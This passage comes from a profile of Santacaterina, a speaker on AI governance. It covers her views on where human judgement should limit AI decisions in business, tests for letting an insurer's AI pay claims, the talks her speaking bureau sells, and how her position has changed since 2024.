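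The hardest part is deciding which decisions a person must make. The 2024 interview notes list business with healthcare and justice as areas where AI should not replace human decision-making. Taken literally, that would stop a card company from letting software approve payments, even though there are far too many for staff to check each one. The bureau's version is more practical, because the bureau promises directors a clearer view of where human judgement limits the use of AI "and where it does not". It also advertises "practical tests" for finding those limits but doesn't describe them.

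The medical and legal cases suggest two tests. A board could measure whether human reviewers correct more decisions than they make worse, and ask whether the decision involves values or rights that the person affected should be able to argue about with another person. The insurer might then let the AI pay claims by itself, since a wrong payment costs less than £5,000, and send every refusal to staff. If a trial showed that staff made refusals less accurate, the insurer could have staff handle only appeals.

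### Conferences and talks for hire

The AI Data & Analytics Network lists her as a speaker at an event, but doesn't give the event's name or year, or the title of her session. The page mentions her book, so it probably dates from 2023 or later. The listing is good evidence that the organisers booked her, but weaker evidence that she appeared or of what she said.

Speakers Associates currently offers three talks by Santacaterina. *Adaptive Resilience: Thriving in a Digital Era* covers where AI gives a company an advantage and where it adds "hidden fragility". *Technology, Innovation and the Ethics of AI* covers the questions for boards and cases where ethical behaviour helps a company commercially. *Creating a Sustainable Digital Future* is for executives who are reorganising a business. It is meant to help them tell whether a change is producing lasting value or technical debt, the extra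 work that software shortcuts create later. The bureau wrote these descriptions, so they are better evidence of what it thinks directors will pay to hear than of what she says on stage. It doesn't name any event where she has given the talks.

The bureau also says she has a profile on "HBR-adjacent" and AI research podcasts, but the only podcasts it names are Scarfe's and Hiott's. HBR is presumably the *Harvard Business Review*, and "HBR-adjacent" doesn't mean that she has appeared in it.

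The bureau's profile, current in 2026, is the most recent account of her position. It assumes that companies will use AI and concentrates on how they can keep judgement, trust and accountability. It doesn't mention consciousness or AGI. Her practical advice has changed little since 2024, when she was already encouraging a balanced approach to adoption. She may have dropped her claims about what machines can never do, or the bureau may have left them out because it thought the philosophy of mind wouldn't interest audit committees. No interview or article from 2025 or 2026 has been found in which she responds to AI's recent results in mathematics or medicine.
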